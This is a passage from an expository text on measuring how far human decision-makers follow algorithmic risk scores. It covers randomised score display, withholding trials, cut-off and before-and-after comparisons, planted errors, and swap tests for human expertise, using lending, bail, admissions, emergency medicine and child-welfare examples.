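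Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove a general version of this result. They study predictions that change what they predict, such as a default forecast that leads a bank to charge more interest and so makes default more likely. In their diagram, the facts affect the outcome both directly and through the prediction. If the outcome is an approver's decision, this matches an office where approvers see both the file and the score. They show that if the prediction is a deterministic function of the facts, its effect on the outcome is not in general identifiable from the data, however many cases there are.

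A small equation shows why. Let x summarise the strength of an application on a scale from 0 to 100, and suppose the score s is equal to x. An approver's inclination to approve is

a × x + b × s.

The weights are a = 1 and b = 0 in the blind office, and a = 0 and b = 1 in the copying office. An approver who gives equal weight to the file and the score has a = b = 0.5. All three have the same inclination on every application because x and s are the same number. A regression program will either fail to estimate both weights or divide the total between them in a way that depends on its settings rather than on the approvers.

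Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify cases where the score's effect can be separated from the effect of the facts it is based on. Random variation in the score breaks its tie to those facts. A recommendation that jumps at a cut-off can also help, if everything else changes smoothly there. They also prove that the effect of a complicated score can be separated from a simple human rule. Suppose the score rises with x along a curve, while approvers' own view of x follows a straight line. Any curve in their decisions must then come from the score. Goldberg's findings make the straight line somewhat plausible, but the analyst has to assume it. A straight line cannot represent the lender's guarantor exception, which matters mainly below the cut-off.

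Ignoring the problem can make forecasts worse. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues ran simulations based on American census data, training a program under one prediction model and testing it under another. When the effect was not identifiable, giving the program the predictions as an extra column made it worse at forecasting outcomes under the new model. A lender could make the same mistake by fitting approvals to the score and the facts together, then using the result to forecast what approvers would do with a new scoring model. The review *Performative Prediction* (2023) repeats the warning for continuous, deterministic predictions and stresses that organisations must at least record the predictions they displayed.

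The facts in a log rarely determine the score completely. If they explain 99% of its variation, the analyst can estimate the score's effect on decisions from the remaining 1%. In an ordinary linear regression, the margin of error is then about ten times as wide as it would be if the score were unrelated to the facts. A larger log can narrow that margin. But if the remaining variation comes from something approvers also saw, such as a credit bureau's file that the log omits, the estimate will be biased however large the log is. The analyst would then find a score effect even in the blind office, after adjusting for the logged facts.

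Adjusting for too much can hide a real effect. An approver who sees a low score may ask for three more months of bank statements and refuse applicants who do not send them:

score → request for statements → missing statements → decision

If the analyst compares only applicants with missing statements, the score may appear to make no difference, even though it prompted the request for those statements. The analyst should therefore adjust only for facts that were fixed before the approver saw the score.

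## How can the effect of the score be separated from the facts of the case?

Adjusting for the case facts fails at the invented lender because the model calculates every score from those facts. An analyst needs applications where the score on the screen changed for reasons unrelated to the applicant. A lender can create such changes by randomization. An analyst can also find them in the lender's history, for instance on the day it replaced its model or in a week when a fault corrupted the scores. All these designs need fields that ordinary approval logs tend to lack.

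| Design | What differs between similar applications | Extra fields the lender must record |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice between two models | Which model's score the approver sees | Both scores, and which one was displayed |
| Random withholding | Whether the approver sees a score at all | The hidden score, and whether it was displayed |
| Jump at a cut-off | Which side of the cut-off a nearly equal score falls on | Every unrounded score with its time, and the cut-off in force |
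| Replacement of the model | Which version was in use | The version, and the inputs as they stood at the decision |
| Accidental error | Whether the displayed score was wrong | The displayed score and the corrected one |
| First judgement before the score | The same approver's view before and after seeing the score | The provisional decision and its time |
| Planted error | Whether the lender altered the score on purpose | The true score, and a test marker that approvers cannot see |

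### Tossing a coin between two models

The most direct experiment would raise some applicants' scores, lower others' and compare the decisions. Lee and colleagues ruled this out for university admissions because it would knowingly disadvantage some applicants. Instead, they used the fact that two equally good models often disagree about the same person. One of their models learned from a single year of the university's past decisions and the other from two years. On applications from one earlier admissions round, the models reached 86.9 and 87.8 on a standard measure of ranking accuracy, where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect.

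For each of 19,545 applications, a computerised coin toss determined which model's score the admissions officers saw, and the officers did not know which model it came from. Scores ran from 1 to 10, with a tenth of applicants at each level. The models gave different scores to 14,305 applicants, or 73.2%. The effect of the score can be estimated only from these applicants, because for the rest the officers would have seen the same score whichever model was chosen.

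Lee and colleagues split the 14,305 according to which model had given the higher score. Within each group, chance alone determined whether officers saw the higher or the lower score.

| Model with the higher score | Applications | Admitted, higher score displayed | Admitted, lower score displayed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year model | 7,166 | 4.48% | 4.20% | 0.29 points |
| Two-year model | 7,139 | 4.27% | 3.71% | 0.56 points |

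(The differences come from unrounded rates.) The estimate is the average of the two differences, weighted by the size of each group:

score effect = 0.501 × 0.29 + 0.499 × 0.56 = 0.42 percentage points.

The standard error is 0.33 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.2 to 1.1. Admission rates rose with the displayed score from either model, so the score would have helped predict admissions in a model with no other inputs. But the experiment gives little evidence that seeing the score caused this pattern.

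The low admission rate makes this result less conclusive than it looks. The university admitted 5.44% of all applicants. Among applicants whose two scores differed, it admitted about 4% when officers saw the lower score. An increase of 1.1 percentage points, the top of the confidence interval, would raise those applicants' chances by more than a quarter. Many applicants also had so little chance of admission that no score could have helped them, which brings the average effect closer to zero. Lee and colleagues therefore looked separately at the 3,561 applicants with differing scores who had received a 9 or 10 from at least one model. The average effect there was −0.5 percentage points, so the score does not seem to have a large effect even among strong applicants. The effect also did not grow steadily with the gap between the two scores.

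The university also used the score in an unusually loose way. Officers could use it to choose which files to read early, but the university didn't use it to admit, reject or route anyone automatically. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that officers may have given the score little weight, or may have taken it seriously while disregarding small differences. In 72% of the disagreements, the two scores were only one or two points apart, and an officer who took the score seriously might still reasonably treat a 6 and a 7 as the same. The result is therefore weak evidence about how staff would respond at a lender whose screen displays "approve" or "refuse".

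The lender could run the same experiment with its old and new models. Suppose the models make different recommendations on 1,500 of 10,000 applications. If approvers grant 70% of these when shown a recommendation to approve and 40% when shown a recommendation to refuse, the score effect is 30 percentage points. Most of the 1,500 would probably lie near the cut-off, so the estimate would not show what approvers do with a score of 20. The estimate is also valid only if one applicant's score does not affect the decision on another. A university with limited places may break this condition slightly, since each admission leaves one fewer place, but Lee and colleagues expected the effect to be negligible with so many applicants.

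### Hiding the score in some cases

A lender with only one model can hide the model's scores on a random selection of applications. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. At a first hearing, the judge could release a defendant on a signature bond (a written promise to return) or demand a cash bond. A clerk numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and the judge received the assessment only for even-numbered cases.

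The preliminary data cover 1,891 cases. The judge chose a signature bond in 705 of 948 cases with the assessment (74.4%) and in 705 of 943 without it (74.8%). The difference is 0.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points by the usual formula.

In both groups, defendants with higher risk scores received harsher decisions, even though the judge had not seen the scores in the odd-numbered cases. Those cases are a real counterpart of the blind office in the previous section, and they confirm that scores and decisions can be associated without anyone reading the scores.

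The trial is weaker evidence about human behaviour in general. Raji and Liu point out that only one judge took part. *Man and machine* argues from the trial's null result that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one judge in one county. The judge also received a printout with the defendant's age and criminal history alongside the scores and the recommendation, so if the assessment had changed the judge's decisions, nobody could have told whether the scores or the history was responsible.

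Later analyses of the trial mostly ask whether the assessment improved decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions* (2024) compares people deciding without help with people who receive recommendations, and calculates limits on how well the algorithm would have done alone. According to *Man and machine*, these analyses found no significant change in the judge's error rates. This doesn't show whether the judge followed the score, because a judge who followed good and bad advice equally often could change many decisions without becoming more accurate.

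Opposite effects on different groups can also cancel out in an average. Imai and colleagues found suggestive evidence that the assessment made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men with high risk scores. The same could happen at the lender on a larger scale. Suppose the lender hides the score on half of its applications and finds the following approval rates.

| Model's recommendation | Share of applications | Approved, score hidden | Approved, score displayed | Change |
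|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 70% | 94% | 98.6% | +4.6 points |
| Refuse | 30% | 20% | 6.7% | −13.3 points |
| All | 100% | 71.8% | 71.0% | −0.8 points |

Displaying the score lowers the overall approval rate by less than one percentage point, but it removes two thirds of the approvals below the cut-off. The analyst should therefore estimate the change separately for each recommendation, which is possible only if the lender stores the scores it hides from approvers.

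These figures can also be used to estimate responsiveness, the share of would-be disagreements in which the approver gives way. Approvers agreed with the recommendation in 89.8% of cases when the score was hidden and 97% when it was displayed. In Raji and Liu's model, the first figure is how often approvers would have agreed anyway, so responsiveness is (97 − 89.8) ÷ (100 − 89.8), or about 71%. The original approval log was equally compatible with a responsiveness of zero.

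Withholding compares a score with no score. This figure can therefore be used as the score effect only if the presence of a score changes nothing by itself, as in Raji and Liu's model.

### When the experiment changes the approver

Imai and colleagues assume that showing a judge the score in one case does not affect the judge's decision in another. Raji and Liu doubt this, because people like to decide consistently. A judge who sees a score in only half of cases might ignore it altogether to treat everyone alike. The judge might also learn which defendants tend to score badly and apply that knowledge to cases where the score is hidden.

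In their model of exposure, responsiveness starts at a baseline b and rises with the share of earlier cases in which the person saw a score:

J = b + a × share of cases with a displayed score.

Suppose b is 0.3 and a is 0.4, and that following every recommendation would raise the lender's approval rate by 10 percentage points. If every approver sees scores on half of their applications, J is 0.5 and the measured effect is 5 points. If half the approvers always see scores and the other half never do, J is 0.7 for those who see them and the measured effect is 7 points. A lender that planned to display every score would need the 7-point figure.

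A trial that hides half the scores can also overstate what would happen under full use. If approvers have limited capacity to act on warnings, they may respond less as the number of warnings grows. Raji and Liu describe a third possibility, in which people lose trust as they see the algorithm make mistakes.

They applied these models to the Dane County data in simulations with two or three invented judges. Changing how often each judge saw the assessment altered the estimated effect by up to a factor of ten for non-white women, a group with only 154 cases, and hardly at all for white men. The formulas determined how the simulated judges behaved, so the exercise shows how large the distortion might be if the formulas are right. Imai and colleagues tested for influence between cases and found none. Raji and Liu reply that the test reshuffles the order of cases but doesn't change the overall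 share of cases with a score, so it could not detect a response to that share.

The lender could measure this by varying how often its 20 approvers see scores. Five might see them on a quarter of their applications, five on half, five on three quarters and five on all. A score effect that rose with exposure would support Raji and Liu's model. However, with only five people in each group, one unusually strict member, such as approver 12, could distort the comparison.

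### Comparing applications on either side of a cut-off

An analyst who cannot run an experiment may be able to compare the approval rates at scores of 59 and 60. The jump between them estimates the effect of the recommendation if nothing else relevant changes at 60. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design. It does not measure the effect of the score itself, so approvers who ignore the recommendation but are influenced slightly by each extra point would produce no jump.

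Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, extend the idea to rules with several inputs. If the lender's model recommends approval only for a score of at least 60 and debts under 40% of income, there is no single line to compare across. Their method makes many copies of an application, changes the inputs of each copy by small random amounts and runs all the copies through the algorithm. If 380 of 1,000 copies come out as "approve", the application has a share p of 0.38. If all 1,000 give the same answer, the application is too far from the boundary to be useful. The analyst then fits

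decision = γ₀ + γ₁ × recommendation + γ₂ × p

to the remaining applications. The coefficient γ₁ is the average difference in the approval rate between applications that were about equally likely to receive each recommendation but received different ones. Narita and Yata use this equation as a first step towards a different goal, which is to estimate what the final decision does to people or organisations afterwards. For the lender's purpose, the first step is enough. It works only if the analyst can still run the exact version of the model that produced the recommendations.

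Many scores are too coarse for this design. Two of the three scores in the Public Safety Assessment run from 1 to 6, and a defendant with a 3 may differ considerably from one with a 4. Scores with smaller steps work better, and unrounded scores work better still. With a score from 0 to 100, for example, the lender can store 59.4 and 59.6 even if approvers see 59 and 60.

Something besides the recommendation may also change at the cut-off. Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where cases with the highest moderate-risk scores received a lenient recommendation after June 2011 and cases with the lowest high-risk scores did not. But a case also moves from the moderate category to the high one at that point, and a judge may react to the category. Albright therefore compared the jump after June 2011 with the jump before it:

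effect of the recommendation = jump after − jump before.

Suppose the lender has always required a supervisor's signature to approve applications scoring below 60, but its screen began displaying recommendations only this year. Last year, the lender approved 60% of applications scoring 59 and 65% of those scoring 60. This year, the rates are 30% and 85%. The signature requirement plausibly accounts for 5 points of this year's 55-point gap, which leaves 50 for the recommendation. If the lender had introduced both on the same day, the analyst could not use the previous year's rates to separate their effects.

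Approvers can spoil the comparison by editing an applicant's income until the score reaches 60. The usual check is to count the applications just below and just above the cutoff. If 40 applicants scored 59 and 120 scored 60, someone has probably been raising scores, and the two groups are no longer alike.

Repeated scoring causes a less visible problem, which *Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) analyses for hospital alerts. A hospital may score a patient many times during a stay and alert staff whenever the score crosses a threshold. Comparing patients whose highest scores fall just above and just below the threshold can then be misleading. The highest score correctly shows who ever triggered an alert, but if an early alert leads to better care, that patient's later scores fall. Some patients just above the threshold would have scored well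 above it without that care, so they were sicker to begin with than the patients just below.

In one of Hait's examples, an alert that reduces the risk of a bad outcome by 4 percentage points appears to raise it by 1. Early alerts in this example lower some later scores and raise others, and these changes cancel out, so the number of patients on each side of the threshold looks normal. Neither comparing only patients very close to the threshold nor adjusting for more patient data removes the error. These results come from mathematics and simulation, and Hait does not claim that any published hospital study is wrong.

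A lender that recalculates the score after each new document could make the same mistake, because approvers may stop asking for documents once the screen shows "approve". Hait's remedy is to sort cases by their first score. Suppose that crossing 60 on the first score raises the share of applicants who are ever recommended for approval from 30% to 100%, and the share approved from 50% to 85%. The effect of the recommendation is then 35 ÷ 70 = 0.5, or 50 percentage points. This estimate holds only if early and late recommendations influence approvers equally.

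### Comparing decisions before and after a change

Albright's comparison relies on a date as well as a cut-off. In June 2011, the recommendations to judges changed but the risk predictions they received did not. McKay (2025), in *Who decides*, reports that adding recommendations changed judges' bail decisions. A score and the recommendation attached to it can therefore have separate effects. If a lender removed "approve" and "refuse" from the screen but kept the score, approvers might behave quite differently.

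*The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2018) compares defendants booked just before a large Texas county suddenly adopted a risk score with those booked just after. After the change, judges released more people without requiring money, and fewer defendants stayed in jail before trial. Poor defendants seem to account for most of the difference. The comparison estimates the effect of the whole policy, which may include new forms, new training and the knowledge that the county wanted fewer people in jail. It provides little evidence about whether a judge would have decided differently if the same defendant had received a different score.

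Replacing one model with another gives a clearer comparison, because approvers have scores both before and after the change. Suppose the lender switches models on 1 March. The analyst runs both models on every application from the surrounding months and groups the applications by the two models' recommendations.

| Recommendations | Approved before 1 March | Approved after 1 March | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
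| Only the new model says approve | 35% | 60% | +25 points |
| Only the old model says approve | 62% | 41% | −21 points |
| Both models agree | 71% | 73% | +2 points |

The third row measures the effect of anything that changed for everyone, such as a busier spring or a more generous mood. Subtracting it leaves an effect of 23 points in each of the first two rows. The most persuasive evidence is that approvals moved in opposite directions in the two disputed groups, since a general loosening of standards would have raised approvals in both.

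This resembles the admissions experiment without the coin toss, so something other than the new model could explain a change in decisions. Lenders often replace a model because something else has changed, such as the law or the economy, and they may retrain approvers in the same week. If the new model penalises gambling debts because the lender has just warned its staff about gambling, approvers will refuse those applicants whatever the model recommends. Introducing the model at different branches on different dates would help, because analysts could see the effect of the warning alone at branches still using the old model. Analysts also need the inputs as they stood when the approver decided, or they will compare the old recommendations with facts that arrived later.

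### Scores that are wrong by accident

Software faults sometimes create the variation that lenders hesitate to create deliberately. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a tool that helps staff on an American child-abuse hotline choose which reports to investigate. Some of the displayed scores were wrong. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), the system had miscalculated inputs about families' previous contact with child welfare services, but staff could still look up the correct records.

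De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff changed their behaviour when the tool arrived, but were less likely to follow its recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval. These findings are compatible because staff gave the score some weight and also checked it against other information.

An error of this kind changes the score without changing the facts of the case. If a fault makes the displayed score 20 points too low for some applicants, the analyst can estimate separately how much weight approvers give to the file and to the score, which was impossible with the previous section's equation.

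Suppose the fault displays a score of 50 for 200 applicants whose correct score is 70. Approvers normally grant 98.6% of applications above the cut-off and 6.7% of those below it. If they grant 80% of these 200, the false score has lowered their approval rate by (98.6 − 80) ÷ (98.6 − 6.7), or about a fifth, of the usual gap between the two groups. If they grant 7%, they are relying almost entirely on the displayed score.

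The errors must be unrelated to anything else that matters to approvers, as with the faulty income import in the previous section. Glaring errors can also make approvers look more independent than they are when a score is only slightly wrong. For example, an approver who notices a score of 12 for a surgeon with no debts may distrust every score for the rest of the day. The lender should also find out when approvers first heard about the fault, since decisions made after a warning email reflect the effect of the email.

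### First judgements and planted errors

The designs so far compare groups of applications. A lender can also look for a change within a single decision by asking the approver to record a provisional answer before seeing the score. The analyst then counts how often approvers switch when their provisional answer conflicts with the recommendation.

People also change their minds simply because they look again. Suppose approvers reconsider 2,000 applications on which they had disagreed with the hidden recommendation, and a coin toss determines whether they see the score before giving a final answer. If they switch on 300 of the 1,000 applications where they see the score and on 50 of the 1,000 where they don't, the score accounts for a change in 25% of the disagreements. Without the second group, an analyst would have attributed the full 30% to the score.

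Recording a first judgement probably changes how approvers work, though. Approvers who must commit to an answer have a reason to read the file, and may then defend that answer against the score. A lender that normally shows the score at once would be testing its approvers under a more careful procedure, and could easily underestimate how much they rely on the score under the usual one. This objection doesn't apply if the lender keeps the new procedure permanently.

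A lender can test the usual procedure more directly by placing some applications with deliberately wrong recommendations in the ordinary queue and checking whether approvers notice. It can hold the facts of the case constant by giving the same file to different people. For example, it might take 40 old applications, remove the names and send each to all 20 approvers, showing ten the true score and ten a false one, which produces 800 decisions. If approvers grant 85% of the good applications with the true score and 55% of the same applications with a false low one, the score effect for those files is 30 percentage points.

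Approvers must not be able to recognise the tests. They may spot an old application by its outdated salary or an employer that has since closed, and 20 colleagues will quickly tell each other about it. An approver who expects tests may become more careful with every file. The lender would welcome the extra care, but the results would then be a poor guide to how approvers behaved before the testing began.

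### Why the results differ between settings

Studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Lee and colleagues varied the value of a score, the Dane County trial varied whether there was one, Albright studied a change in the recommendation, and Sloan and colleagues studied a whole policy. The same office could show no effect from changing a score's value and a large effect from the policy as a whole.

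Studies also measure different outcomes. A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) concludes that reforms based on risk scores in Kentucky and Virginia had little to no impact on incarceration, yet Albright found that recommendations changed bail decisions in Kentucky. Both findings can hold if some affected defendants would have left jail, or stayed there, under either type of bail. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of research by Stevenson and Doleac, higher scores in Virginia led to longer sentences and lower scores to shorter ones. Such changes can cancel out in the total, much as the two rows of the lender's withholding experiment do.

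How an organisation presents a score, and what rules and customs surround it, probably also affect how often people follow it. The university's officers received a rough signal and had a tradition of judging the whole applicant. Hotline staff had to ask a supervisor before departing from the recommendation. Kentucky's judges received a recommended decision as well as a prediction. People would probably follow the score more often where departing from it takes effort or invites blame. But no study here varied these conditions while holding the rest constant, and Lee and colleagues say their experiment cannot identify which features of the university's process mattered.

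Judges may also use a score for purposes its designers did not intend. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) draws on interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts. Under pressure from heavy caseloads, legal duties and public scrutiny, they invoked scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions. A judge who cites a high score to defend a detention but does not mention a low one may in some cases be following the score and in others be justifying a decision already made. The latter cases would raise the agreement rate without adding to the score's effect. Interviews cannot establish how common either is, but they give a reason to expect the effect to differ between courts that use the same tool.

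The score's influence may also change over time. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's judges used the scores less over the years, so a trial in the first months of a new tool could overstate its eventual effect. By contrast, Raji and Liu's exposure model predicts that a tool's influence grows as people see it more often.

Pooling the studies has not resolved these differences. *Man and machine* describes a review by Viljoen and colleagues (2019) of 22 observational studies, which found that risk assessment was associated with lower odds of incarceration (odds ratio 0.63). At a court that would otherwise jail 30% of defendants, this would mean jailing about 21%. However, over half of the studies had a serious risk of bias, and the reviewers rated the strength of the evidence as low.

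### The ethics of changing what approvers see

If approvers do follow scores, an experiment that alters the scores will cause some applicants to lose a loan, a place at university or their freedom. The harm increases with the scores' influence. Researchers cannot defend the design by pointing to a small effect, because they learn the size of the effect only afterwards.

Lee and colleagues relied on two safeguards that did not depend on the result. They had no clear reason to prefer either model, so no applicant received a score that they knew to be inferior, and people made every final decision. An ethics board approved the study, and the admissions office helped design it. They still accept that applicants who received the less favourable of two scores "bore a real consequence of the design". Without the experiment, the university would have used one model for everyone, and some applicants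 would still have done better under the other. The two-year model, for instance, scored applicants who were the first in their family to attend university about half a point higher on average than the other model did.

Hiding a score leaves the approver with the whole file, but it can still harm applicants if people decide worse without the model. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the judges in their setting were less accurate than the algorithm when they overrode it. Deliberately showing a false score for a real applicant is much harder to justify. The lender can avoid doing so by planting errors only in closed applications, where no one is waiting for an answer.

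An accidental scoring error doesn't need approval as an experiment would, but the lender still has a duty to the applicants it affected. It should preserve the faulty scores for analysis and reopen the refusals, beginning with applicants whose corrected score is above the cut-off. In an experiment with two models, it could similarly protect applicants by giving a second reading to everyone refused under the less favourable score. The analyst would use only the first decision, so the second reading would not affect the estimate. The lender would have to not tell its approvers about the second reading, because people who know that a colleague will catch their mistakes may take less care.

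## Are the overrides judgement or noise?

An approver who overrides the score may be exercising judgement or choosing at random. At the invented lender, two approvers each decide on 300 applicants scoring between 55 and 59, of whom 20% would default on a loan. Each overrides the model by approving 100 of the 300. Approver 3 picks the 100 at random, so the default rate would be about 20% among both the approved and the refused. Approver 9 reads the files, and the rates are 10% among the approved and 25% among the refused. The two approvers have the same agreement rate, and a score-only model predicts their decisions equally well, so telling them apart requires data on what happened to the applicants afterwards.

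Real decision-makers can be just as hard to tell apart. Most of the American bail judges in Angelova, Dobbie and Yang's *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023) did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random, though 10% beat the algorithm. Yet the skilled and unskilled judges overrode at similar rates, at similar risk scores and for similar-looking defendants. They seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances. The unskilled judges were more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else had committed a violent offence while on release.

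### Swapping decisions between matched cases

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, offer a test for this kind of extra information, which they call ExpertTest. It treats each human decision as a forecast. An approval forecasts that the applicant will repay, and a refusal forecasts a default. The null hypothesis, the claim that the test tries to reject, is that the decision adds nothing to a forecast based on the recorded inputs:

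P(outcome | decision, inputs) = P(outcome | inputs).

The inputs can be every recorded fact about the case. They can also be the score alone, which gives a special case:

P(repayment | decision, score) = P(repayment | score).

The choice of what to match applicants on affects what rejecting the null hypothesis means. If approvers accept low-scoring applicants who have guarantors, and guarantors make repayment more likely, a test that matches only on score will reject the null. But a better model could have learned the same thing from the guarantor column. If the test matches on all the recorded facts, rejecting the null suggests that approvers used information the log does not contain, such as a telephone call to an employer.

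The test has five steps:

1. Pair each case with another that has the same inputs, or nearly the same, starting with the closest matches.
2. Count the errors in the real decisions. An approved applicant who defaults is an error, and so is a refused applicant who would have repaid.
3. Toss a coin for each pair, and on heads swap the two human decisions while leaving the outcomes where they are.
4. Count the errors again, and repeat the coin tosses perhaps 1,000 times.
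5. Find the share of these shuffled versions that have fewer errors than the real decisions, breaking ties at random.

This share closely approximates the p-value, the probability of doing as well as the approvers did by luck. If the decisions contain no information beyond the inputs, the two applicants in a pair are interchangeable, so swapping their decisions should remove errors as often as it adds them.

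In the example below, six pairs of applicants have matching scores. The outcome for each refused applicant is whether they repaid a similar loan elsewhere, as reported by a credit bureau.

| Pair | Score | One applicant | The other applicant | Effect of a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | Approved, repaid | Refused, defaulted | 2 more errors |
| 2 | 57 | Approved, repaid | Refused, defaulted | 2 more errors |
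| 3 | 58 | Approved, repaid | Refused, defaulted | 2 more errors |
| 4 | 56 | Approved, defaulted | Refused, repaid | 2 fewer errors |
| 5 | 52 | Refused, defaulted | Refused, repaid | None |
| 6 | 59 | Approved, repaid | Refused, repaid | None |

The approvers made four errors, two in pair 4 and one each in pairs 5 and 6. A swap changes the number of errors only if both the decisions and the outcomes in a pair differ, so only the first four pairs matter. Four coin tosses have 16 equally likely results. One leaves two errors, fewer than the approvers made, and four leave exactly four, the same number. Counting each tie as a half gives a p-value of (1 + 4/2) ÷ 16, or about 0.19. The approvers were right in three of the four informative pairs, but luck could easily explain that. If they had been right in 30 of 40, the p-value would be about 0.0007.

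As with the shuffled employment column, the program must swap only between applicants with nearly the same score, or approvers who merely follow the score will appear to be using judgement. Alur and colleagues simulated 500 cases with three inputs and a forecaster who used only those inputs. When they forced every case into a pair, the test falsely detected expertise in every run. In another simulation with closer pairs, this happened only 3% of the time.

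The test can also detect useful human information when people predict less accurately than the model. Alur and colleagues simulated an expert who saw a useful fact that the algorithm did not, but combined the facts crudely. The expert's average squared error was twice the algorithm's, but the test still detected the extra information in 94% of runs. An organisation could use such an expert's opinion to improve its forecasts, even if letting the expert decide alone would be unwise.

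### What emergency doctors added to a risk score

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients who came to three American emergency departments with bleeding in the digestive tract between 2014 and 2018. The Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard formula, rates such patients from 0 to 23 using nine facts such as pulse and blood pressure. The emergency doctor decides whether to admit the patient. Alur and colleagues counted an admission as correct if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to return within the same period.

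Judged by accuracy alone, the doctors did poorly. They admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had one of these bad outcomes, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone who scored above 7 would have been right 79% of the time, but it would have sent home 27% of the patients who had a bad outcome, whereas the doctors sent home about 1%. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and sent home 2% of these patients, so the score was at least a serious alternative to the doctors' judgement.

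The swapping test still favoured the doctors.

| Pairs used | Same nine facts: swaps that add / remove errors | p-value | Same score: swaps that add / remove errors | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 / 1 | 0.061 | 4 / 0 | 0.043 |
| 250 | 12 / 1 | 0.003 | 11 / 2 | 0.004 |
| 500 | 21 / 2 | below 0.001 | 21 / 3 | below 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 / 4 | below 0.001 | 71 / 5 | below 0.001 |

Every match was exact up to 500 pairs. In the last row, 265 of the pairs matched on nine facts were not identical, compared with 5 of those matched on the score. One plausible source of the doctors' extra information is blood-thinning medicine, which makes severe bleeding more likely. The score omits this medicine, but doctors can ask patients whether they take it.

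These results are very unlikely to be due to luck, but they rest on few patients. Of the 1,808 pairs matched on nine facts, only 70 could affect the answer, because doctors admitted both patients in most pairs. The definition of a bad outcome may also make the doctors' decisions look better than they were. Urgent treatment in hospital counts as a bad outcome, so a discharged patient with the same bleeding is counted only after dying or returning to a hospital in the same group. Alur and colleagues partly answer this by saying that a specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decides on the treatment, and that they could see most returning patients.

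A rejection also does not show how much the doctors relied on the score, because the test does not measure whether they looked at it. A doctor could copy the score in nine cases out of ten, use excellent judgement in the tenth, and still pass.

### College advisers and the two-thirds figure

In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) applied the test to a setting where people act on cases instead of forecasting them. Georgia State University had run a randomised trial of intensive advising, supported by software that flagged students at academic risk. Five advisers recorded their actions at each meeting from a list of 20 types, such as recommending a schedule or sending the student to career counselling. After cleaning, the data covered 424 students and 3,507 meetings.

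The researchers paired students with similar characteristics at enrolment and swapped the advisers' actions. They checked whether each type of action was associated with high grades that term or with returning for the next one. They also tested for associations with bad outcomes, because a good adviser will spend more time on students in trouble. After correction for the number of tests, five types of action had p-values below 0.05. For example, helping a student build a degree plan was associated with high grades, and discussing problems with progress towards a degree was associated with lower ones.

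Those five types made up 5,615 of the 8,385 actions (67%), so Schechtman and colleagues estimate that about two-thirds of the advisers' actions were plausibly targeted using information outside the algorithm. This estimate is easy to over-interpret because it counts every action of a type that passed, including any routine ones, and two of the five types passed with a p-value of 0.04995. The matching also used facts from enrolment, so advisers could produce a significant result by reacting to last term's grades, which software could also have read.

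A more basic difficulty is that an adviser's action may change the outcome. Schechtman and colleagues call an action expertly targeted if it helps the student, the adviser chose it because of information the algorithm lacked, and that information is part of why it helped. They prove that nobody can establish this from records of inputs, actions and outcomes alone, by constructing two causal models that generate identical records even though only one of the models contains any expertise. Students who receive a recommended schedule may come back next term because the adviser chose well for them, or they may have asked for a schedule because they already planned to come back.

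To choose between such explanations, the researchers read the advisers' notes. Advisers wrote about money problems, family circumstances and career goals, and one case involved a student whose medical condition ruled out long walks between classrooms. The notes are more convincing evidence of targeting than the p-values, though they cover only what advisers chose to write down. For a lender, the equivalent would be a free-text reason for each override, written before anyone knows whether the borrower repaid.

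### Do overrides narrow racial gaps or widen them?

People often defend human discretion by arguing that it can correct an unfair model. The best-known evidence comes from the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose faulty scores De-Arteaga and colleagues studied. In 2022, Cheng and colleagues reported that the hotline's staff reduced the racial disparities in the scoring tool's recommendations. The county then supplied corrected data, which the team reanalysed in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022).

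| | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The tool-alone row shows the result of investigating every child rated high-risk, which the county never intended to do automatically. A stricter rule limited to the tool's top category would have covered 32.5% of Black children and 20.8% of white children, still a wider gap than under the staff's decisions.

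But random overrides would also narrow the gap, so a narrower gap is not evidence of judgement. If staff had reversed about 30% of the tool's decisions at random, the gap would also have fallen from 17.9 points to about 7. Random reversals would have left the rate for white children at 50%, so this is not exactly what happened, but the gap alone cannot rule out a large random element. Alternatively, as the first row suggests, staff may have kept deciding much as they had before the tool arrived.

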